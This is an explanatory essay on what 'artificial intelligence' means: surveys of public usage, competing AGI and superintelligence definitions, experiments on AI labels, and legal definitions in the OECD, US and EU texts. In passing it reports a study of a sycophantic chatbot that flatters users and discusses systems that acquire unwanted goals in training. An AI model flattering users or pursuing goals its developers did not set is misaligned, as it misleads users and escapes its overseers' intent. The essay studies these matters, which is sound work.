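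A Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 American adults in late 2024 found a wide gap between this everyday sense and a broader one. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reports that 36% said they had used a product with AI features in the past week, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Yet 99% had used at least one of six kinds of product that Gallup classed as AI-enabled:

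- weather apps or websites
- streaming services
- online shopping
- social media
- navigation apps
- voice assistants

Half of the people who said no had used five or six of them.

Maese concludes that most people don't realise they are using AI. That is true by Gallup's definition, "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". But some of them may know that a navigation app calculates clever routes but not call it AI. An interviewee in TechRadar's *The AI conversation is a mess* said that when people hear that spam filters and fraud detection are AI, they often reply that they didn't know these "counted". They seem surprised more by what the term covers than by what the products do.

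Among the people who said they had not used AI that week, 35% had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, although nearly all the AI researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues had counted Siri as AI.

Other figures suggest that the narrowing was still far from complete. Brookings cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while only 33% had ever used a chatbot. So at least 24% of adults thought they regularly interacted with AI but had never used a chatbot, and for them "AI" must have included something other than chatbots. Chatbots have become much more common since, so this group might well be smaller today.

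Some specialists use the term more broadly than before. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, distinguish two current meanings: the research programme that aims to create computer-based agents capable of reaching goals, and the methods used in that programme, including search, expert systems, optimisation and control engineering in robotics. They think the meaning has been shifting towards the methods since about 2010, when "AI" became a buzzword that everyone wanted to be associated with. The second meaning could cover the optimisation software that a delivery company uses to plan its routes, even if the software's makers have no interest in building agents.

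"AI" has a wide and a narrow sense, much as "drink" can mean any drink or only an alcoholic one. Context usually makes clear which sense is meant, but often can't in a survey question or a rule. If a university forbids students to use AI in their essays, most will take this to mean chatbots, but in the wide sense the rule might also ban spelling correction, machine translation and a search engine's ranking of results. A student who used a translation program could honestly sign a statement that she had used no AI and still have broken the rule in its wide sense.

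The success of general-purpose models has probably made "AI" more ambiguous. It has given the term a new narrow sense, but doctors, researchers and pollsters still use the broad one.

### "AGI" from a distance and up close

If "AI" covers too much, people could use another name for the strongest systems. The usual candidate is "AGI", which researchers with the older, more ambitious goal had already adopted. In 2026 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued that this term had also stopped being useful.

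Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. This vagueness did little harm when the term came into use in the early 2000s, because AI then did single jobs, such as recognising postcodes or detecting card fraud, and was far from meeting any definition of AGI. The vagueness becomes a problem as AI gets closer, because the differences between the definitions start to matter.

The differences between definitions matter because progress has been what Toner calls "jagged". Models are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so they can meet one definition years before another. If machines improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, they would meet all the definitions at about the same time. The table is based on definitions Toner collects, and its last column gives one thing that would rule a system out.

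| Definition of AGI | Source | Would rule a system out |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | It needs constant supervision |
| At least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Google DeepMind | It does worse than people at most of them |
| Has all the cognitive capabilities that people have | Demis Hassabis | It lacks one of them |
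| Can efficiently learn skills outside its training data | François Chollet | It learns new skills very slowly |
| Solves varied problems, controls itself, and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings | Pennachin and Goertzel | It has no feelings |

Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so the second and third definitions come from the same company, but systems could reach "most" many years before they reach "all". No test of ability could settle whether a system meets the last definition.

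As evidence that models are now inside the cloud, Toner notes that people she takes seriously said AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She thinks the term "AGI" was already failing in November 2022, because ChatGPT was general in a way no earlier system had been but below human level in most respects.

She finds that people use "AGI" mainly for two purposes. The first is to predict that everything will change at some point. For this she recommends naming the event and saying why it matters:

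- AI that does all AI research and development, which could make progress accelerate sharply.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy or chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

The other purpose is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for that she suggests saying so directly or using "superintelligence". She recommends concrete milestones to people who expect enormous changes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

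Some of her replacements are clearer than others. People can check whether a laboratory still employs human researchers, or whether chip factories run without workers, though a half-automated laboratory would be a borderline case. "As adaptable as humans" has much the same problem as "AGI", since a system might adapt quickly to a new programming language and slowly to a new kitchen. Consciousness is harder still to check, because there is no agreed test for it. But even her unclear milestones have an advantage over "AGI", because people who disagree about whether AI is conscious at least know what they are disagreeing about, while people who disagree about AGI may mean different things by the term.

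In a January 2024 post defending the term "AI", Willison conceded that AGI is "infuriatingly hard to define" but considered the vagueness useful for telling people what ChatGPT is not. Saying "ChatGPT isn't AGI" didn't require an exact definition as long as ChatGPT fell short of every common one.

He wrote this two years before Toner's essay, and her argument explains why it is less convincing now. Once serious people say that current models are AGI, denying that a system is AGI requires a definition after all. The denial still works for the Swedish screening software, which nobody considers AGI, but calling the software "specialised" conveys the same thing. Toner allows one vague use, the slang "AGI-pilled", which describes people who expect AI to become very good very soon. The word describes an attitude, so it doesn't need a precise milestone.

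### "Superintelligence"

Toner thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy as "AGI" but still useful, because today's systems are far from any version of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2014, when he described an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" leaves some room for dispute, but a model that a specialised program can still beat at designing proteins doesn't seem close to meeting the definition.

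Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain. Erler and Müller give the example of Deep Blue, which IBM said was not AI. In this sense superintelligence has existed since 1997, so a claim that it has arrived may mean only that a program is unbeatable at one game.

One reader replied to Toner that "superintelligence" was already acquiring strange and misleading definitions, as "AGI" had, and blamed people who gain from claiming that a hard goal has been reached. The reader remembered simpler meanings from a decade earlier, when AGI meant matching an average person at every task and superintelligence meant matching all of humanity. Governments can blur the word too. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that a September 2026 US executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind.

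## Whether the word misleads the people who hear it

Critics of the term "artificial intelligence" often complain that it makes people overestimate machines. Surveys and experiments can test this claim. Researchers can ask people what they think "AI" means, or give two groups otherwise identical descriptions of a machine, calling it "AI" to only one group. The term misleads if the people who hear "AI" end up believing something false that the others don't.

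### What people think of when they hear "AI"

Krafft and colleagues cite a 2019 British survey of 1,078 adults, *Scary Robots*. In it, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. The researchers thought the 42% who wrote about computers doing things like thinking had given a plausible description, a higher share than they had expected. About 25% mentioned robots.

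Krafft and colleagues report the last group as people who thought AI was the same thing as robots. But the count seems to include anyone who mentioned robots, and someone who describes AI as "the software inside robots" isn't confusing the two. Still, Cave and colleagues worried that people who picture robots will fear armed machines and overlook biased software. Another 36 answers were little more than a word like "scary" or "creepy".

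Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February 2026, when chatbots were common. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the first type of AI that came to mind for 5,119 American adults. Chatbots came first (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Fewer than 0.5% thought of driverless cars, according to the full results in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

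The surveys that found 25% and 8% of people associating AI with robots aren't directly comparable, because they took place in different countries and asked different questions. One asked people to describe AI, which invites a definition, and the other asked for a type of AI, which invites an example. The same person might answer "computers that think" to the first and "ChatGPT" to the second. Chatbots have surely become a more common association since 2019, but these figures can't be used to measure how much less people now think of robots.

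*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* claims that public discussion now largely equates AI with language models and chatbots. Pew's figures support only a weaker version of this claim, since 35% of Americans gave one of these as their first example of AI. Many also use the word more broadly than their first example suggests. In the same survey, 66% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 49% used chatbots, so at least 17% must have had something else in mind. The same calculation gives at least 24% for 2024.

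In a survey of 30,698 people in Britain by DSIT (2026), the government's science and technology department, 97% had heard of AI, compared with 85% in the 2019 survey. Fewer feel they understand it. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work*, a survey of 1,189 adults, 17% said they could explain AI in detail, 63% partly, and 17% not at all.

People often describe AI in humanlike terms. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that 10% of about 12,000 metaphors for AI likened it to a brain, 8% to a robot and 5% to a library. Daniel Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, found that British people compared AI to "brains, machines, monsters, and fakes". But a metaphor is weak evidence that someone holds a false belief. One person who compared AI to a robot trying to think added that it has no feelings.

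### Experiments that change only the name

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on names for software that makes decisions. In the first, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one of ten names and no other information. They rated how far they agreed with statements about the software, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements credited it with human qualities, such as free will, intentions and emotions, and others concerned its abilities.

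In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the software judged Chris's work in a call centre from recordings of his calls. In the other, it chose which machine parts he should check in a factory. The stories called the software by one of six names, or replaced it with a human manager. Participants rated how much they trusted the decision, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings:

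| Name | Human qualities (1–5) | Ability (1–5) | Trust in judging Chris's work (1–7) | Trust in assigning his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.23 | not tested | not tested |
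| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.45 | not tested | not tested |
| Human manager | not tested | not tested | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People credited "artificial intelligence" with more human qualities than they did most of the other names, which supports the critics. But its average rating of 2.39 was below the scale's midpoint of 3. People who read the term mostly disagreed that it had qualities like free will, though less firmly than those who read "computer".

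They also rated AI as more capable than an algorithm or a statistical model, but not more capable than a computer. Langer and colleagues then asked whether the system would be better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather, evaluating X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The name made no significant difference, so their most direct test of whether "AI" makes people overestimate machines found no sign that it does. The researchers caution that the comparison with a person may have led people to treat all ten names as "not a human".

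The trust ratings are harder to interpret. In the call centre, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and "sophisticated statistical model" most, apart from the manager. The gap was large, at 1.19 points or almost one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). In the factory, people trusted "artificial intelligence" slightly more than "sophisticated statistical model", but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. The job mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher in the factory than in the call centre.

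If people trust the same software at 2.48 under one name and 3.67 under another, at least one group trusts it too much or too little. But we can't tell which, because the stories don't show how good the software is.

Two teams studying the same question could also reach different conclusions just because they used different names. In the factory story, people trusted an "algorithm" significantly less than a human manager, but the difference between a "computer program" and the manager wasn't significant.

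### Whether "AI" sells products

Mesut Cicek and colleagues found in six experiments with more than 1,000 American adults that people were less willing to buy a product when its description included the term "artificial intelligence". If the word made people expect too much, it should have helped sales instead. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one of the experiments, in which two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one version included the term. People were apparently less willing to buy because they trusted the product less. Lower trust had a stronger effect for products that seemed risky to buy.

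Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that they had compared "AI" with "high tech". Because "high tech" is itself a selling point, some of the difference may come from its appeal rather than from any dislike of "AI". A company that only deleted "AI" might therefore gain less than the experiments suggest.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared AI with people instead. It asked 396 people about companies that used either an AI or a person to make sure the company behaved morally. People were more willing to buy from the company with the AI. For one type of product, average willingness to buy was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. So "AI" lowered people's willingness to buy when the alternative was "high tech", but raised it when the alternative was a person doing a job that people may not trust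 other people to do.

In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people judged a company, knowing both whether it said it used AI and whether it really did. They gave a company that secretly used AI an average of 2.12, compared with 3.39 for one that truthfully said it used none, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations. A company that falsely claimed to use AI suffered no comparable penalty. This suggests that customers may not do much to discourage companies from putting "AI" on ordinary software. But because the participants knew the truth, the experiment can't show how many customers would have believed the false claim.

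### AI labels on texts and chatbots

Many websites now label text and pictures made by AI, so researchers have tested whether people judge the same content differently when it has a label. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people read health information written by either a person or a language model, with a label that was sometimes false. These were the average trust scores:

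| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by a language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Readers trusted the language model's texts more than the human ones, but an AI label lowered their trust in both, by 0.11 points for the human texts and 0.14 for the model's.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that people considered content less accurate when it had an AI label. The label had little effect on their interest in the content, their support for the policy it described or their general worry about misinformation. Anyone who doubts an accurate article because of its label has been misled, so this experiment comes closer than the trust studies to showing that the word can mislead. But such readers would be underestimating the machine's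 work, while critics of the term mostly worry that people overestimate it.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference to users' opinions of it in one study. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who received advice from a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. One group saw no label, and another saw a label that disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI. The two groups' opinions of the chatbot differed by less than 0.08 standard deviations on every measure. Most of them probably already knew they were talking to an AI.

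Two other groups saw stronger labels, one warning that the chatbot was sycophantic and the other describing its possible impact. These labels lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the advice swayed people. This gives some support to the preference for specific descriptions over the word "AI", since only the specific labels changed people's opinions. It also suggests that people who say they trust a machine less may not rely on it less.

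### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its software looked for markers that editing programs and image generators leave in a file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. A photograph could get the same label as a fully generated scene if an AI tool had removed a speck of dust from it. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on his picture of a basketball game.

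The phrase "made with" in Meta's label was part of the problem, because it can simply mean that AI was one of the tools used. In that sense, the label was arguably true of a retouched photograph, but many viewers would take it to mean that AI had produced the picture. "AI" also covered both removing dust and inventing a scene, so viewers couldn't tell from the label which had happened.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that had only been edited with AI, but kept it in view for pictures that AI had generated. The new wording is less likely to mislead, mainly because it is a weaker claim. The September change is probably more useful, because the word "AI" alone doesn't show whether a picture was generated or only edited.

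This case doesn't show how many viewers the first label misled, because the complaints came from photographers, who knew how they had taken their pictures. Wrong labels may also do lasting damage. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels on images, found that their trust in the labels was fragile when some were wrong.

### How to test for false beliefs

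Most of these experiments measured trust, liking or willingness to buy, rather than beliefs about how a machine works. A shopper who understands an "AI" television may still avoid it because they dislike AI, for example out of worry about jobs.

A better experiment would ask questions with known answers. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to two groups, calling it "an AI" for one and "a text-prediction program" for the other, and ask whether it looks up every fact before answering. If it doesn't, but 40% of the first group and 25% of the second say that it does, the choice of name would account for a 15-point difference in false belief. Langer and colleagues came closest to this with their statements about free will and emotions, where the term "artificial intelligence" made people somewhat more inclined to give the wrong answer.

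Their results also come from before ChatGPT. Many people have now used chatbots, which could make the name matter less. It could also lead them to expect unrelated software to behave like a chatbot, which a 2021 study could hardly have detected.

Even if "AI" misleads people today, a new name might not be better for long. "Decision support system" doesn't contain the word "intelligence", yet people credited it with almost as many human qualities as "artificial intelligence". They credited "computer" with the fewest, although journalists in the 1940s called computers giant brains. Now people use computers every day, and the name suggests an ordinary machine.

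"Sophisticated statistical model" may sound sober partly because few people know what one is. It was the least familiar of the ten names Langer and colleagues tested. If newspapers started using it for chatbots, readers would soon associate it with chatbots too.

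## Whether laws and official statistics can work with the term

Companies need to know whether a law on AI covers their software, so lawmakers usually write their own definition, which may include things that few people would call AI and leave out things that many would. Surveys of how many businesses use AI have a related problem, because the results depend on what respondents think the question means.

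### The wording of three definitions

Many legal definitions derive from one published in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives defined by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The US Congress adopted nearly the same words in a law of January 2021 (now 15 U.S.C. § 9401, *Definitions*). Congress added that AI systems perceive their environment, turn these perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to suggest options. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy refers to this law for its definition.

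The OECD revised its definition in 2023. It dropped the requirement that objectives be "human-defined", added "content" to the list of outputs, and added the condition that a system "infers" from its input how to produce those outputs. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses almost the same words.

| | OECD 2019 | US Code | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
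| Main requirement | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus the three steps | Infers how to produce outputs | Infers how to produce outputs |
| Mentions content, such as text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Optional |

The law professor Paul Weitzel (2025) reviews legal definitions of AI in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Wayne Law Review*. He points out that a law with the phrase "human-defined objectives" would stop applying to a system that had begun to pursue its own goals, the kind of system lawmakers most want to control. He thinks the OECD's revision has the same fault, because he takes an "implicit" objective to be one that follows from the stated objective.

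The European Commission interprets "objectives" more broadly. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), implicit objectives include those that people can deduce from a system's behaviour and those that arise from its training data. On that reading, a program that picked up an unwanted goal in training would still be an AI system. The American wording is harder to apply to such a program, though a court might decide it is enough that the developers defined some objective at the start.

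### A governor, an autopilot and a spreadsheet

Three simple cases show which words in these definitions do the work. Two are familiar, Watt's governor and the software autopilot of a modern airliner. The third is a regression, which fits a line to data. Suppose a kiosk sold 32 ice creams on a day when it was 10 °C, 46 at 20 °C and 72 at 30 °C. The line that makes the squared errors as small as possible is

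sales = 10 + 2 × temperature

so a spreadsheet would predict 60 ice creams for a day of 25 °C. Nobody typed in the 10 or the 2. The software calculated them from the data, much as training sets the weights of a neural network, except that there are two numbers here and not billions.

| | Governor | Modern autopilot | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD 2019 | Arguable: is moving a valve a "decision"? | Yes: "decisions" | Yes: "predictions" |
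| US Code | No: it doesn't build "models" | Probably: "models" | Probably: "models" |
| OECD 2023 | Probably not: "infers" | Unclear: "infers" | Probably: "infers" |
| EU AI Act with the guidelines | No: "computationally driven" | No: rules that only people defined | Probably not: "basic data processing" |

The governor is hard to exclude under the OECD's 2019 wording, because it is a machine, a person chose its target speed, and it influences a real environment by moving a valve. The first sentence of the US Code's definition has the same gap, but the definition then lists three steps, and the governor fails the second because it doesn't analyse anything to build a model.

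The governor seems to fall outside the 2023 wording because its weights and linkage fix its response in advance, leaving it nothing to infer. Weitzel reads "infers" more loosely, arguing that a sundial infers the hour from the angle of the sun and a mercury thermometer infers the temperature. On that reading, the governor qualifies. The Commission avoids the problem by requiring an AI system to be "computationally driven".

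Congress has also used a broader definition. The one in the defence authorisation act for 2019 includes artificial systems that work in changing and unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight". A governor meets that description when workers connect and disconnect looms all day. The definition also includes systems designed to think or act like a human and systems designed to act rationally, which together cover nearly every box of the Russell and Norvig grid that Sweeney used. It is very broad because a system has to match only one of several rival accounts of AI.

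The American and European definitions differ most clearly on autopilots. An autopilot's software estimates the aircraft's position from measurements and steers by the estimate, which seems to match the three steps in the US Code, even though engineers wrote every rule. But the AI Act's preamble says that the definition shouldn't cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission adds that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the way developers build a system, using techniques such as machine learning. Under the European definition, an autopilot that used a neural network to recognise runways would therefore have an AI component, while today's usual kind would not.

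The AI Act's wording seems to cover the regression, since the spreadsheet derives a model from data, but the Commission's guidelines probably exclude it.

### What the European Commission excludes

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They describe four kinds of system that can infer to some extent but may still fall outside the definition:

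- Systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods. One example is a learned model that approximates the physics of clouds so that a weather forecast runs faster.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, using a standard spreadsheet or drawing a chart of sales.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a formula.
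- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

IBM said that its chess machine Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf was right that its method came from AI research, but by these guidelines the machine would probably not count as AI under European law.

The Commission is less consistent about programs that follow hand-written rules. It lists expert systems and search methods among the techniques that make something AI, and gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example, but a few pages later it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". People wrote the rules for both XCON, which configured DEC's computers, and Deep Blue, yet XCON would probably count as AI while Deep Blue would not.

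Linear and logistic regression appear in the first group, but the sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that regressions are outside the definition, or only that systems for speeding up regressions are. The Commission explains that such models don't go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of use may indicate this. This resembles the AI effect, in which a technique stops being called AI as it ages. Long use can't be decisive, though, because companies have used neural networks to read cheques since the 1990s, and the Commission plainly counts neural networks as AI.

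The Commission excludes any simple prediction system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Suppose a neural network predicts how many patients will arrive at a hospital each day and is wrong by 12 on average. If using last week's average as the forecast gives the same error, the network seems to fall outside the definition. If more training cuts its error to 8, it falls within the definition, though it is still the same kind of program. The Commission presumably wanted only to spare trivial forecasts from regulation, but its wording excludes more than those.

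The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that the guidelines didn't give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. The Commission says that the guidelines aren't binding, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

For most software the uncertainty doesn't matter, because the Act puts duties only on certain uses. The kiosk would have no duties even if its ice-cream forecast counted as an AI system. But the Act treats judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A bank might do this with a logistic regression, which weights facts such as income and missed payments and converts the total into a probability that the customer won't repay. If that counts as an AI system, the bank's software may need risk management, testing, event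 logs and human oversight. Otherwise the bank avoids those duties, while a rival that does the same job with a neural network has to meet them.

One can defend treating regressions and large networks differently, because a regression's weights are much easier to interpret. But a regression fitted to unfair past decisions can repeat those decisions just as closely as a network can.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists its main changes as longer deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and clarifications of scope, with no new definition of an AI system. For some products, though, lawmakers made the definition less important. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they also amended the separate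 laws on aviation and machinery. For machinery they moved to a "sectoral approach", because two sets of rules for one machine could overlap. Someone who builds an autopilot may therefore learn more from aviation law than from trying to settle whether the product is AI.

### How policy documents define AI

The definitions above mostly describe what a system does, but many policy documents compare machines with people. Krafft and colleagues, who asked 98 researchers about the Roomba and other devices, also read 40 English-language documents on AI policy, published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and non-profit groups. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the rest, 57% of the definitions emphasised a likeness to human thought or behaviour. A British parliamentary committee, for example, wrote of software that simulates "elements of human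 behaviour".

In a second survey, by contrast, 86 of the researchers chose between sample definitions, and 65% preferred one about reasoning correctly or achieving goals to one about imitating people. Sweeney found the same divide between researchers and dictionaries in 2003.

Sorting definitions takes a lot of judgement, and two members of the team initially agreed on only 56% of the 18 definitions that researchers had written themselves. The team therefore also tried a cruder check, counting how many definitions contained the word "human". It appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. The sample of 18 is small, but the three comparisons agree, so the gap between researchers' definitions and those in policy documents is probably real.

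Krafft and colleagues worried that a definition based on human likeness suits imagined future machines better than software already in use, and that policy written with it might overlook that software. They recommended the OECD's 2019 wording, which covers existing devices such as number plate readers because their output influences what the police do. It also covers the Roomba, which decides where to turn, so a legislator who adopts it settles whether the Roomba is AI, a question that divided the researchers. A legislator can reasonably do that, but the same wording also covers the kiosk's spreadsheet.

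For a later and wider review, Weitzel collected a hundred policy documents from 62 countries, other jurisdictions and international bodies. He describes the review as covering one hundred definitions, but only 68 of the documents contain one. He found the documents through news reports, law firms' alerts and similar sources, and says the list isn't comprehensive. It mixes binding laws with national strategies and diplomatic declarations, and includes some bills that never became law, such as one that California's governor vetoed.

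He counted how many of the hundred documents mention each element. The last column recalculates his counts for the 68 that have a definition.

| Element of the definition | Documents | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | 79% |
| Learning or adapting | 46 | 68% |
| Producing outputs | 42 | 62% |
| Likeness to people | 36 | 53% |
| Objectives | 33 | 49% |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 | 46% |

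The 53% for likeness to people is close to the 57% that Krafft and colleagues found, but Weitzel counted every definition that mentions a human attribute, while Krafft and colleagues counted only those that mainly emphasized comparison with people.

A missing definition does the most damage when a document puts duties on people who can't tell whether those duties apply to them. Weitzel is therefore too harsh in treating the 32 documents without a definition as failures. Several are Chinese regulations on narrower subjects, such as recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and a law on recommendation algorithms doesn't need to define AI. Others are diplomatic texts, such as the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and companies don't have to work out whether such a declaration covers their products.

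His most quoted finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in a way that would include a sundial. This depends on reading each phrase as broadly as possible. A court would normally read the phrases together and consider the law's purpose, so it would be unlikely to apply the law to a sundial.

Part of his case against the AI Act relies on the wrong text. He writes that the Act would cover a pocket calculator if its preamble didn't exempt systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", but his own appendix lists that wording as part of a British bill.

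Two of Weitzel's other criticisms of the Act are more serious. The first is that "basic data processing" doesn't mark a boundary. Alan Turing showed that a machine able only to read, change and move along symbols on a tape can, with the right instructions, carry out any computation, so ChatGPT is basic data processing repeated a great many times. This is literally true, but the Commission means what the whole program does. We can tell a novel from a shopping list even though both are made of letters. The phrase therefore does mark a boundary, though a vague one.

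The second criticism concerns the word "system". A program that hires outdoor workers, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, might need data from a weather app to work out how many workers to hire, and be unable to function without it. No definition of intelligence could settle whether the two are one system, or whether the weather app's makers therefore have legal duties. The question will come up often because modern programs constantly use each other's code and data.

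*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* claims that legal texts define AI in "wildly disparate terms". Weitzel's appendix supports this for strategies and guidance. Iceland's policy, for example, describes AI as a way of getting machines to do human work. Recent binding texts are more consistent. Colorado, Texas, the Council of Europe and the EU all use the OECD's revised phrases with small changes, so a company that operates in all of these places can work from nearly the same wording, even if its meaning is disputed.

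Weitzel doubts that any single definition will work everywhere, and advises lawmakers to decide whether they would rather have one that is too broad or too narrow. A treaty on autonomous weapons should probably define them too broadly, because developers will look for loopholes and the harm from failing to cover a weapon is severe. A rule on telemarketing can be narrow, since failing to cover a few calls does less damage than burdening every small app developer.

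### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it requires federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, read the order as a sign that changes to federal legislation might follow.

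Until somebody changes the definition, the new name covers whatever the old one did. If the kiosk's regression meets the definition in the US Code, an agency that used the same method to forecast its stationery orders would also be using "super intelligence". Nobody's legal duties have changed, because those depend on the definition, and they would be the same if Congress had called the category "Class 7 software".

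A taxpayer who learns that super intelligence sorts her letters, and doesn't look up the definition, may picture something far more powerful than the program doing it. The order also creates practical work, which Dickey calls a terminology challenge. A contractor whose internal rules cover "AI" now has to make sure that they also apply to federal documents about "SI", while the term in state and European laws is still "AI". Anyone drafting a federal rule about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, an intellect far beyond people's, will need to explain that the rule doesn't cover programs such as spam filters.

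### Laws that name something else

Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty of defining "artificial intelligence" by specifying the decisions that worry people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds the federal government, applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of human decision-makers, and expressly includes hand-written rules and regression.

Suppose a public office could rank applications for housing aid by adding up points under a formula that officials wrote, fitting a regression to past decisions, or training a neural network on them. The EU's AI Act would probably exclude the formula and cover the neural network, and lawyers would probably disagree about the regression. Canada's approach covers all three. That makes more sense for a family wrongly ranked last, because the family needs an explanation and a way to appeal regardless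 of the method.

A rule that names the decision is also vague at the edges, because a search engine, a calculator or a well-organised filing system assists an official's judgement too. A British bill on public authorities' automated decisions tried to deal with this by exempting systems that do calculations people would otherwise do by hand and fully understand. That might exempt the points formula, so the line the Canadians had avoided returns in another place. But this line depends on whether officials understand the calculation, which an inspector can at least investigate by asking them to explain it.

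British guidance on auditing takes a similar approach. It applies to anyone who uses statistical models of personal data to make predictions about people, whether they call it AI, machine learning or "complex information processing", the name that Newell and Simon preferred in 1956. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter gives no technical definition, and asks its signatories to concentrate on algorithms that could do serious harm, particularly to vulnerable communities. The charter can work without a definition because its signatories have volunteered, but a company facing a fine would want a more precise one.

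The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

The threshold is an exact number, so people can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer could stop slightly below the threshold, and a better training method could produce a more dangerous model with less computing. Weitzel expects any such threshold to catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones as methods change. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission revise the threshold and consider other evidence, such as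 the number of users. The Act still relies on the word "AI", since its rules on computing apply to "general-purpose AI models".

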